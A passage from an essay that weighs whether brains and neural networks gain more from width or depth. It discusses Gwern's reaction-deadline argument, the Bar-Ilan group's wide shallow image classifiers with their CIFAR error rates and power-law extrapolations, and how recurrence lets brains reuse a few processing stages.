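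Gwern has suggested that such deadlines explain why brains are so large. A deep, narrow brain might need fewer neurons, but a faster predator could eat the animal before the signal had passed through all the layers. Evolution may therefore have made brains wider, with many more neurons than they would need without deadlines. Gwern compares this with Gato, a DeepMind model that its developers kept small so that it could control a robot in real time. A much wider network could also have met the deadline, but it would have needed many more parameters and more training.

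The contrasting case is *Portia*, a jumping spider with a tiny brain that hunts other spiders in their webs. Its prey mostly stays still, so it can spend hours walking around a web to attack from the right direction, or try different signals until one fools its prey. Gwern takes this as a sign that animals with small brains can behave very intelligently when they have time.

If this explanation is right, brains are wide because animals need to act quickly, which gives little reason to think that wide networks learn better. But it is a conjecture supported by one example, and *Portia* differs from other animals in many ways besides how quickly it must act. The example also doesn't show that more layers would help. A plan that takes hours takes far longer than a single pass through any brain, so the spider must use the same circuits many times.

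### Wide image classifiers from Bar-Ilan University

Ido Kanter's group at Bar-Ilan University in Israel makes a stronger claim for width. According to Neuroscience News' *Outsmarting AI*, Kanter compares deep networks to skyscrapers and the brain to a very wide building with few floors. In a study published in *Physica A* in January 2024, the group tested versions of three image networks, LeNet-3, VGG-5 and VGG-16, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. They found that errors fell as a power law as the number of filters in the layers increased. A filter is a pattern detector that scans the whole image, so the number of filters is a measure of width. However, the results suggest that extra filters reduce internal noise faster in deeper networks, which would be an advantage of depth.

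An earlier paper by the group, Meir, Tevet and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient shallow learning as an alternative to deep learning*, gives error rates on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten categories:

| Network | Layers | Filters in the first layer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Widened LeNet | 5 | 27 | 13.7% |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 64 | 6.5% |

The widened network still made twice as many errors as the deep one. The claim that shallow networks can match deep ones depends on extrapolating the power law, in which error is proportional to the number of filters raised to the power −0.41. LeNet would then need about 130 filters in its first layer to match VGG-16, nearly five times as many as in the widened version. Halving the error takes about 5.4 times as many filters and about 30 times as much arithmetic. The power law also implies that the error can fall to zero, which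 is impossible if some pictures are ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

If the power law holds, LeNet would match VGG-16 with less than 60% of the arithmetic per training example. But widening VGG-16 reduced its errors at nearly the same rate as widening LeNet did. *Scaling in deep and shallow learning architectures* (2024), also in *Physica A*, found that adding filters to shallow networks changed how their errors grew with the number of categories in much the same way as adding layers did.

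The group argues that current graphics processors are badly suited to wide, shallow networks. In its tests, a LeNet with 2,304 filters in the first layer ran about 900 times slower than one with six. But most of that slowdown comes from the extra work the wide network had to do. The part of the arithmetic that grows with the square of the width was about 147,000 times larger, so the processor was probably much more efficient on the wide network.

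### Few stages, many passes

The comparison with shallow networks is also incomplete because brains are recurrent. Later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and neurons within an area influence one another repeatedly, so even if a brain has only a few stages from input to output, it can use them many times. At 15 ms per step, it can take more than 60 steps in one second and more than 600 in ten. When a person has time to think, the brain is therefore more like a looped model than a 10-layer transformer that makes one pass.

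The Bar-Ilan group's 2024 work on delays also uses time in place of some hardware. Signals in its network take routes with different delays, so a single output gives the scores for different categories at different moments. On CIFAR-10 the network was 93.5% accurate, compared with 93.2% for an ordinary network with ten outputs, but it needed about ten times as many weights in most of its layers.

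Recurrence weakens the claim that brains do all their work in a few sequential steps. It doesn't refute Gwern's argument about deadlines, since an animal under attack may have time for only one quick pass. A fair test of the comparison with brains would let a wide, shallow network run its layers repeatedly before it answers, then measure how its accuracy changes as the deadline gets shorter.
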